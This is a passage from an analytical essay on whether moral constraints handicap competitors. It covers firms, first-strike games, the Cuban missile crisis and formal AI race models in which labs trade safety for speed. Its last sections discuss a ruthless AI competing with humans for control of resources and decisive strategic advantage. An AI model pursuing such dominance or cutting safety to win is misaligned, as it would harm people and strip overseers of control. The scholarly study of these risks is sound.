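Customers who prefer the higher standard make φ′ negative, and staff or investors who accept less money to work with an ethical firm reduce c′. If customers would pay 6 cents more per box and staff would give up 5 cents in wages, the better conditions would cover their own cost. But then a farmer with no scruples would provide them too, because customers reward good conduct whether or not the farmer is morally bound to it.

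The cancellation fails when a supplier cannot adjust its price. Doctors on a fixed fee cannot attract patients by charging less, but they can by handing out sick notes or opioids. More competition lowers standards if patients want these things and raises standards if customers prefer ethical suppliers.

A supplier that has to break even may also be unable to afford its standards. The egg farmer cannot spend 10 cents a box on his hens if he makes only 5. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition is intense and customers prefer the lower standard, every supplier ends up close to the standard of the least scrupulous profit-seeking firm, even if all the other suppliers are non-profits. They cite Arnould and colleagues, who found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from profit-seeking ones put more weight on financial results when they paid and replaced their managers. Shleifer's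 firms with no profit to spare are in much the same position, so the two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The result also assumes that suppliers care about harm in proportion to how much they sell. But someone who follows a rule may care only about whether he breaks it. Suppose an owner would give up 1,000 a year to avoid misleading customers, and misleading them brings in an extra 1 per customer. He stays honest with 800 customers but not with 1,200. Competition that leaves each firm larger would make him more likely to mislead customers, while competition from many new small firms would make him less likely to. An owner with an absolute rule would stay honest however many customers he had, so competition could not change his conduct but might put him out of business.

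Customers must also know which firm did what. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, changed this one assumption so that customers see only an industry's average conduct. In an industry of ten firms, each firm then gets a tenth of the credit for its own good behaviour but bears the whole cost. More competitors therefore mean lower standards if customers care about ethics. The result reverses if customers prefer misconduct, because each firm gets only a tenth of the reward for behaving badly.

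### Forty-five experiments on competition

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. In one design, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they got another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which made lying more tempting. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

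On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The true effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect depended on whether misconduct helped a participant win, though they had limited statistical power to detect such differences.

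These results count against any simple claim that competition corrupts people. They bear less on Shleifer's argument, because the participants competed with strangers for a few minutes and nobody went bankrupt for being honest. The experiments measured how competition changes conduct, but a firm that keeps its standards can still lose its market.

### Enforcement against everyone

Ao and Wu distinguish their moral AI, which binds only its user, from contracts, escrow accounts and platforms whose rules bind both sides. Suppose a court or platform fines anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma, and let f be the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Cheating a cooperator now brings 5 − f, while cooperating with one brings 3. Once f exceeds 2, even a selfish person does better by cooperating, whatever the other side does. Both sides then cooperate and get 3, and a moral rule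 against cheating doesn't reduce its holder's payoff, because cheating is no longer profitable.

Weaker enforcement can still help if cooperators also tend to meet one another. With a penalty on every defection, the condition for unconditional cooperators to out-earn defectors becomes

a > (1 + h − f)/(3 + h).

If f is 1, the extra chance they need falls from one half to one quarter where cooperators are common. Where cooperators are rare, it falls from one third to zero, so any amount of sorting is enough.

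The difficulty is catching people. If a cheat has only a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, the fine must exceed 20, which is four times what he made. Shleifer points out that some misconduct is especially well hidden. A trader who has to bribe an official for a permit he was entitled to anyway has a reason to complain, but when he bribes the official to lower his taxes, neither of them has a reason to report it, so the police may never hear of it. The trader can then undercut competitors who pay their taxes in full.

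Shleifer therefore expects little from regulation where the state is weak. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes countries richer, and richer countries can spend more on enforcement and ethical conduct. Honest traders may still go out of business before that happens.

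## When striking first pays

A cheated company can absorb the loss and take its business elsewhere, but a state that suffers a surprise attack may lose its army before it can respond, and no court will fine the attacker. A rule against striking first therefore looks dangerous to the state that follows it, but the danger depends on why a rival might attack. The rival may fear being attacked first, or it may expect to gain something at little loss to itself.

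### Fear and temptation

Suppose two armed neighbours must each choose whether to wait or strike. The table shows one neighbour's payoffs. The last two rows differ only in the payoff for striking a peaceful neighbour.

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Strike (stag hunt)** | 2 | 1 |
| **Strike (prisoner's dilemma)** | 5 | 1 |

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them leaves his post to chase a rabbit. In this game, each neighbour does better by waiting if the other is peaceful, since waiting then brings 3 and striking brings 2. Striking is better if the other is about to attack, because it brings 1 instead of 0. If q is the chance that the other strikes, waiting brings 3(1 − q) on average and striking brings 2 − q, so waiting is better as long as q is below one half.

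Two neighbours who expect the worst of each other will both strike and get 1 each. If one has a visible rule against striking first, the other has nothing to fear and waits, so both get 3 and the rule's holder gains 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the neighbour strikes anyway, because striking gets it more than waiting even when it has nothing to fear. The rule then leaves its holder 1 worse off, as it did the honest company.

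In the stag hunt, the rival doesn't have to be sure that the rule is genuine. If it would otherwise put the chance of attack at 60 per cent, a one-in-six chance that the rule is genuine lowers that estimate to 50 per cent. The rival needs much more trust when striking first is nearly as good as peace. If striking first yields 2.9 instead of 2, the rival strikes whenever it puts the chance of attack above one in eleven, so it must be about 85 per cent sure that the rule is genuine to hold back.

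Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that a pure stag hunt would lead to war, because two governments that both preferred peace could talk. But talk may not be enough at these payoffs. A state planning to attack also wants its neighbour to wait, since it then gets 2 instead of 1, so it would offer the same assurances as a peaceful state. A state with a reputation for never lying would have an advantage, because its neighbour could believe its assurances.

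Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives another reason for mistrust: leaders cannot bind their successors, so a president's conscience may reassure a neighbour only until the next election. Governments can also overlook the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did or if both did, but not if neither did.

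### Fearon's condition for peace

Fearon illustrates temptation with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly helped the companies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help the gunslingers, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

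To apply this to states, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Let f be A's chance of winning a war if it strikes first, and s its chance if B strikes first. War costs them c_A and c_B. If A's share of the prize in peacetime is x, it has no reason to attack as long as x ≥ f − c_A. B gets 1 − x in peacetime and expects 1 − s − c_B from attacking, so it has no reason to attack as long as x ≤ s + c_B. Some split satisfies both conditions only if

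f − s ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left-hand side is the first-strike advantage and the right-hand side is the combined cost of war. If the advantage is larger than the cost, at least one party will want to attack, no matter how they divide the prize.

In the next table, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. If the two sides are equally likely to strike first, A expects 0.35 from war in every row.

| A's chance of winning if it strikes first / second | First-strike advantage | A's share in a stable peace, both free to strike | A's share in a stable peace, only A bound |
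|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.4 | No stable split | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 | No stable split | 0 to 0.25 |

When the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, peace is possible without any moral rule. If A adopts one, B no longer has to leave A 0.45 to prevent an attack. A can still defend itself, which would bring it 0.25 (0.4 less 0.15), so the smallest share A may have to accept falls from 0.45 to 0.25. B may not be able to push A that low. If A holds half the prize, B gets 0.5 from peace and would expect only 0.45 from attacking, so A has good reason to think a threat by B to attack is a bluff.

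The wider range of stable splits can also help A if the prize is hard to divide. Suppose the prize is two provinces worth 0.4 and 0.6. Without the rule, whichever side got the smaller one would attack, because it could expect 0.45 from attacking. If A is bound by the rule, it can hold the smaller province in peace and get 0.4 instead of the 0.35 it expects from war.

When the chance of winning is 0.9 for the side that strikes first and 0.1 for the other, each side needs at least 0.75 to give up striking first, so no split is stable. A's rule against striking first makes peace possible, but B still needs 0.75. That leaves A with at most 0.25, compared with the 0.35 it would expect without the rule, so the rule is a handicap. If B kept trying to strike first, a bound A would always suffer the first blow and expect −0.05, an option loss of 0.40. B's willingness to accept a peaceful split restores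 at most 0.30 of that, leaving A at least 0.10 worse off. Peace saves the 0.30 that war would have destroyed, but B gets all of it, plus at least 0.10 that A would have expected without the rule. If B adopted the same rule, any split would be stable, and an even one would give each side 0.5.

The middle row is the most favourable to a moral rule. Two free states cannot keep the peace there, but a bound A can get up to 0.45 from a peaceful split, compared with 0.35 from war. More generally, suppose the two sides are equally matched and war costs each of them c. A rule held by one side can then replace war with a peace that benefits its holder when the first-strike advantage is between 2c and 4c. If c is 0.15, this range is 0.3 to 0.6. Above 0.6, the rule always leaves its holder worse off than war would.

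Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders thought it very important to strike first in July 1914, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of stable bargains and so makes other disputes harder to settle. The condition also applies only to technology that improves the attacker's chance of winning. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat both more likely may discourage war, because states that care most about survival will avoid the risk. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, likewise argues that a greater offensive advantage can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

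A rule against striking first is less useful against a rival that attacks because it is growing weaker. Such a rival fears the demands that the stronger side will later make and may win without attacking. Fearon considers this motive more common than fear of an imminent attack. A believable promise by the stronger side not to exploit its advantage would do more than the rule to remove this motive.

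### Schelling on surprise attack

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

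Schelling asked whether such suspicions could build on one another until two rational people had a reason to shoot. His main example is the stag hunt above with payoffs on a different scale. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through madness, accident or a preference that the other had misjudged. If that chance is 20 per cent for each side, both still choose to wait and each averages 2.28, so the suspicions add nothing to the original danger. But if one side's chance rises slightly above 50 per cent, the other strikes in self-defence. The first side foresees this and strikes too, so both get 1.

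This gives a visible rule some value even against a dangerous rival. Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and A has none. If B otherwise waits, A averages 1.4 by striking and 1.2 by waiting, so A strikes. B expects this and strikes too, which leaves both with 1. If B knows that A will not strike first, B has no need to strike in self-defence, and A averages 1.2 and B 2.4. The rule remains an asset to A until B's chance of attacking irrationally reaches two thirds.

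Schelling derived this range for a side that physically cannot take its enemy by surprise. He suggested that a country might visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they cannot do business until both locks are on. Such measures can serve the same purpose as a moral rule and are often easier for a rival to check.

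Each side's suspicion increases the other's when it makes a mistaken attack more likely. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A frightened country will respond on less evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and requires less evidence too. Both might agree to use less sensitive systems, but neither could easily verify how long the other would wait to be sure. A rule against striking first offers limited protection, because a country that sincerely follows it may still attack when it wrongly believes it is retaliating.

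*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) provides a formal basis for some of Schelling's ideas. When players dislike risk, aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side discourages it in the other. This suggests that visible restraint will calm some rivals and embolden others. But small losses and a large first-strike advantage also make a first strike tempting in Fearon's model, so even a rival calmed by restraint may attack.

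### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis's *security dilemma* is the problem that many things a state does to protect itself make others less safe. How severe it is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell weapons meant for defence from those meant for attack. These two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
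| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | Arms still alarm neighbours, but all can be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable: defence is safe and aggressors give themselves away |

When attack is easier than defence and offensive and defensive forces look alike, a rule against striking first puts a state at a serious disadvantage, and others can't easily tell that the state follows it. If the forces look different, the state can show its restraint by buying only defensive weapons, though it may still suffer for it. When defence is easier, the rule is only a small handicap, but it also makes little difference, because even a selfish state has no reason to attack.

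Leaders' beliefs about their weapons can matter more than the weapons' actual effects. Before the First World War, most leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, so they behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had understood this, Europe would have been in the doubly stable world.

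### Forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear weapons can make restraint much less risky if enough of them survive an attack to retaliate. Strategists call these *second-strike forces*, and missiles on submarines are the standard example because they are hard for an attacker to find. According to Jervis, a state that can withstand a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does before choosing, so it has no need to strike first out of fear.

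In the case with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, B expected to gain 0.75 from striking first. Suppose A puts missiles on submarines, which raises B's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.9. B now expects to gain nothing from attacking, so it keeps the peace however small its share. The largest share that A can safely hold while following its rule rises from 0.25 to the whole prize. This works only if the rule allows retaliation and B believes that A would retaliate.

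This can change what counts as a sensible arms agreement. Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack may be a reason to prefer more missiles rather than fewer, because enough must survive to punish the attacker. If a first strike destroys nine missiles out of ten, a country with 20 has 2 left, while one with 200 has 20. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he added that a force that can survive a first strike also guards against attacks triggered by accidents and false alarms. A government that won't lose its weapons by waiting can take longer to check whether a warning is false.

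The protection has limits. Jervis notes that better methods of hunting submarines could bring back the advantage of striking first. He also expects violence and mistrust to continue over issues smaller than the survival of the homeland, where nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At their first meeting, on 16 October, President Kennedy's advisers broadly agreed on removing the missiles by force, and the arguments for a sudden air strike were strong. Six days later, Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. *Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) uses Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings to study how moral objections affected this decision.

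The best-known objection came from the president's brother Robert, the attorney general. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he told colleagues on 19 October that "a sneak attack was not in our traditions" and that thousands of Cubans and many Russians would die without warning. In his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), he wrote that he had compared the plan to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor from the first day, but the recordings contradict this. On 16 October he favoured an invasion and wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify it. John McCone, who ran the CIA, and George Ball of the State Department made the moral comparison before he did. Even on the afternoon of 19 October, he argued that eliminating the Soviet threat now would be better for later generations.

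Tierney concludes that the comparison with Pearl Harbor was enough to make the president reject an attack without warning. The timing supports this, because the president objected to a warning until Ball spoke on 18 October, and then began to favour one. But there were also practical reasons for caution. In the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that an air strike would destroy at most two thirds of the missiles. The next day, according to McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962), McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor gave a 90 per cent probability of success but could not promise to destroy all the missiles. The president later told members of Congress that "you would do the Pearl Harbor attack and you'd only get half".

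The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 3,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Even so, the Soviets might have fired any missiles in Cuba that survived a US strike. That risk was also a reason for restraint, and no record can show exactly how much of the decision not to strike was due to conscience.

Restraint carried the risk, as Taylor warned, that the Soviets would hide the missiles and the United States would lose perhaps its last chance to destroy them. Little evidence suggests that a reputation for restraint offset this risk by reassuring Moscow. President Kennedy had told Congress in 1961 that American arms would never strike the first blow, but three weeks later he backed the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Tierney reports that both Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and Fidel Castro thought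 an American attack quite likely.

President Kennedy feared that a surprise attack would be a nearly fatal shock to the Western alliance. The blockade avoided that shock and gave Khrushchev time to back down. On 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a moral objection can influence a government even when it thinks its security is at stake. It is weaker evidence that the objection was an asset, since nobody knows how the Soviets would have responded to an air strike. The constraint was also narrow. Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack but was prepared to bomb the missiles after a warning if the blockade failed.

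### Israel's attack in 1967

Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 shows how much a first strike can achieve. In May, Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, in an attack that a rule against striking first would have prohibited. After six days of war, Israel held the Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

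The result does not show how Israel would have fared if it had waited. In Fearon's terms, the war gives some idea of Israel's chance of winning if it struck first (f), but little idea of its chance if Egypt struck first (s), and the first-strike advantage is the difference between the two. American intelligence analysts had expected Israel to win even if Egypt attacked first, though more slowly. Egypt may not have been about to attack, and Menachem Begin, a member of the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that it was.

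Fear and temptation are also hard to separate here. Israel was a small country with obvious reason to fear the large army on its border. But Powell (2006) gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example of an issue whose outcome affects later bargaining power. Such an issue can give a state a reason to fight even if it expects no attack.

A known Israeli rule against striking first might have changed what Egypt did in May, but it is hard to say in which direction. Egypt moved its army after the Soviet Union wrongly reported that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egyptian leaders might have doubted that report if they had believed Israel would follow such a rule. They might also have felt safer about closing the straits. Israel had long said that it would treat a closure as an act of war, so its leaders could have accepted the rule and still argued that Egypt had already broken the peace.

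## When the winner takes everything

In a winner-take-all contest, the runner-up gets nothing, so a moral constraint that makes a competitor slightly weaker can lose it the whole prize. When the loser can try again, the winner has some reason to behave well. Egypt and Syria, for example, lost badly to Israel in 1967, but both survived and attacked it six years later.

### How a small handicap grows

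How much a slight weakness matters depends on the contest's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead in strength changes the chance of winning. If two sides have strengths A and B, a standard formula gives the first side's chance as

Aʳ / (Aʳ + Bʳ),

where r is the decisiveness. The table shows what happens to a side that is 10 per cent weaker than its only rival, when the prize is worth 6.

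| Decisiveness (r) | Weaker side's chance | Expected payoff | Loss compared with equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.23 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 2.35 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 3 |

Decisiveness magnifies an advantage as much as a disadvantage. Suppose a rule reduces its holder's strength by 10 per cent but attracts allies and staff who raise what remains by 12 per cent. If that help arrives before the contest ends, the holder is 0.8 per cent stronger than an otherwise equal rival and wins 54 per cent of the time when r is 20.

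Compounding has the same effect as decisiveness. Suppose a rule cuts a company's annual growth factor by 10 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.35. After 20 years the company has 12 per cent of its rival's strength, so even when r is 1 it wins only 11 per cent of the time. This matches the table's result for r = 20 because both calculations raise 0.9 to the twentieth power.

Progress in AI may compound unusually fast, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario, which is assumed and not forecast, where AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a short delay can become a large gap near the end. By Gan's formulas, a lab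 that runs one month late is 2 per cent of the scale behind after six months, but 25 per cent behind when the leader finishes.

### Why a final victory weakens restraint

Repeated dealings kept selfish companies honest because a cheat lost future business. A cheat who wins outright has no such worry. Suppose that cheating a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a chance v of bringing final victory, after which the cheat collects 5 in every round and the victim can do nothing about it. Otherwise both sides defect from then on. If w is again the weight on the next round, selfish companies can keep cooperating only if

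w(1 − v) ≥ 1/2.

When v is zero, the threshold for w is the familiar one half. When v is one quarter, w must be at least two thirds. Once v reaches one half, no level of patience w below one is enough.

Partners also lose their power to refuse if the winner no longer needs their money, work or consent. And nobody is left to punish the winner for breaking a promise. A party that kept its word only to protect its reputation would then have no reason to keep it. Anyone choosing whom to support before the contest is over therefore has more reason to value a real constraint. In the earlier contest between two large states, the small state joined A because it expected A to share the prize after winning. If A had been honest only because it expected future dealings, the small state would have had good reason to stay out.

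The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the extreme case, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the situation. One that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals is also harder than destroying them. A state lacks a decisive strategic advantage if it could destroy every rival but would itself be destroyed in the retaliation, or if its rivals could recover and overthrow it later. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed.

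### A race in which everyone cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e measures hostility between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

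If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n with n teams. The two balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more hostility therefore both reduce safety. The next table applies the model's formulas when μ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

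| Teams | Hostility (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. The risk also falls if capability matters more than risk-taking. With μ at 2, the second row becomes 0, 33 and 42 per cent. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

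Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team with a rule of full safety, but their model can be applied to one. Suppose two fully hostile teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ is 1. Without a rule, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team has a visible rule of full safety, the other can take fewer risks and still win often enough, so it raises its own safety level to 0.82. The constrained team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises to 0.33. The rule is an asset because the response effect, about 0.21, is larger than the option loss, about 0.13. The constrained team still does worse than its rival, which expects 0.54.

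The rule works much less well if every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the constrained team leads by 0.1 and the teams are fully hostile (e = 1). Without the rule, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1 and win, for an expected payoff of 0.1. With the rule, the other team sets its safety just under 0.9 and always wins, so the leader's payoff is 0. But if e is 0.5, the leader expects 0.2 without the rule and 0.45 with it, because it benefits when the rival succeeds, and the rival is fairly safe. So even a rule that guarantees defeat can benefit the team that follows it, if losing is tolerable and the alternative is a probable disaster.

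In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by adding a decisiveness parameter that works like r. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. They also correct the earlier finding about information. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of rivals learning that they are far apart in capability outweighs the danger of their learning that they are close.

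Their history of the atomic bomb roughly fits this. Early on, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the path to a bomb became clearer, secrecy and spending increased. But the war was also escalating, so the effect of decisiveness is hard to isolate.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

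*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states seeking superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a disaster, and C can exceed 1. The leader's chance of winning depends on its lead divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty, so decisiveness is high when uncertainty is low.

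They describe four "worlds", which differ in what each state has reason to do. The examples below use their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last two columns compare a leader that is free to race with one that has a visible rule of pausing. If the lead is zero, either state can be treated as the "leader".

| World | Lead | Cost of disaster (C) | Stable outcome if both are free | Free leader gets | Constrained leader gets |
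|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 0 | 1 | Both race | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Preemption | 0.2 | 1 | Both race | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Trust | 0 | 2 | Both race or both pause | 0.13 or 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subversion | 0.2 | 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Safe Harmony | 0.2 | 4 | Both pause | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In Preemption, the rule is a serious handicap if the states are evenly matched, but only a slight one if its holder is well ahead. Trust is a stag hunt, so a visible rule raises its holder's payoff from 0.13 to 0.50 if mutual suspicion would otherwise lead both states to race.

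In Subversion, where the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still does better than if it raced too. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 0.88 to 0.62, and Roussel and colleagues write that safety there "acts as a handicap". But racing would lower the leader's payoff from 0.51 to 0.45, because the risk of disaster would rise from about 6 to 15 per cent. A purely selfish leader would therefore also pause, so a moral rule requiring it to pause would not lower its payoff.

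With a lead of 0.2, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the range drops to between 0.6 and 2.2. If σ instead doubles to 0.2, the range drops to between 0.7 and 1.6. So when C is 2.5, either change makes the laggard pause, because a smaller advantage leaves it less to gain from winning and a larger σ means racing improves its chances less.

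The results depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. That figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those answers concern AI's effects overall, not the difference between racing and pausing. The model also uses the same number for the risk of racing and for the speed that racing adds. Recalculating with a 5 per cent risk widens Subversion to costs between about 0.5 and 5.9. With 30 per cent, Subversion disappears at this lead and Trust partly replaces it. Since nobody knows the right figure, the model is better evidence that such a world is possible than that the real one resembles it.

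The word "pausing" also overstates what happens in the model, since a state that pauses can still finish first. The race has only two states, and each chooses once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a stable pause. Gan likewise finds that each lab has more reason to hurry when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the danger it adds.

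*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relaxes the assumption that firms choose only once. Two firms push a technology forward until they stop, and the risk of ending the industry rises as they advance. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite limit, because a firm that has reached it knows that its rival will follow if it stops. The limit is further out when more of the prize depends on being ahead. In one example, the technology can go more than three times as far when a firm's share of the prize rises moderately steeply with its lead as when the firms always split the prize evenly.

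Stopping first is riskier when a firm's rival is slow to notice, because the rival keeps advancing in the meantime. If firms notice slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. If each firm also doubts strongly enough that the other would ever stop, it becomes the only stable outcome. A moral rule that makes a firm stop first can therefore save both firms or leave that firm behind, depending largely on how soon its rival can see that it has stopped.

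There is some evidence that people who fall behind take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, though this result was exploratory and not significant in every analysis. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Because unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, the experiment did not test whether a player who was behind would endanger everybody.

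### Can good agents copy ruthless ones?

The race models assume that safety slows a competitor down. Christiano's more hopeful strategy-stealing assumption implies that humans with AI on their side could gain influence over the future as effectively as a ruthless AI with the same resources. Suppose such an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and an equally good strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep about 99 per cent of the total.

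The argument assumes only that equally good strategies exist for people with other aims, not that anyone watches the AI and imitates it. Christiano regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists many ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make AI pursue their aims. Carlsmith asks what could go wrong even if they knew how.

Besides deontological constraints, such as the rule against lying discussed earlier, Carlsmith lists several related problems:

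- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent wants to avoid.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile human beings, while their rivals have no such weak point.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- An agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values can save the cost of preventing that.
- An agent that stops to reflect may lose to one that simply acts, even if the second agent would regret its choice on reflection.

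Coordination can prevent waste that hurts every competitor, but not a disadvantage that benefits a rival. Arms races are wasteful in this way, as is a race to colonise space that burns resources everyone would prefer to save. Moral constraints can involve either problem. Two cheats in the prisoner's dilemma would both prefer a rule that binds them both. But suppose a rule against lying makes whoever follows it 10 per cent weaker in a contest for a fixed prize of 6, with r at 20. A liar facing an honest rival expects 5.35, and would expect only 3 if both were honest, so the liar has no reason to agree to the rule.

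Subversion falls between these cases. At a cost of 2, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and only 0.12 if both states pause, so it will reject a simple agreement to pause. But a pause would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.51 to 0.88, so the leader could promise the laggard a fifth of the prize in return for pausing. The leader would then expect 0.70 and the laggard 0.30, which is better for both than racing. However, the leader would have to hand over this share after winning, when nobody could force it to. A leader that the laggard trusts to keep its word even then can make a deal that an equally strong but unscrupulous leader cannot.

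No such deal is possible with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would object to the waste and might agree to stop, but a locust would refuse because it values the burning itself.

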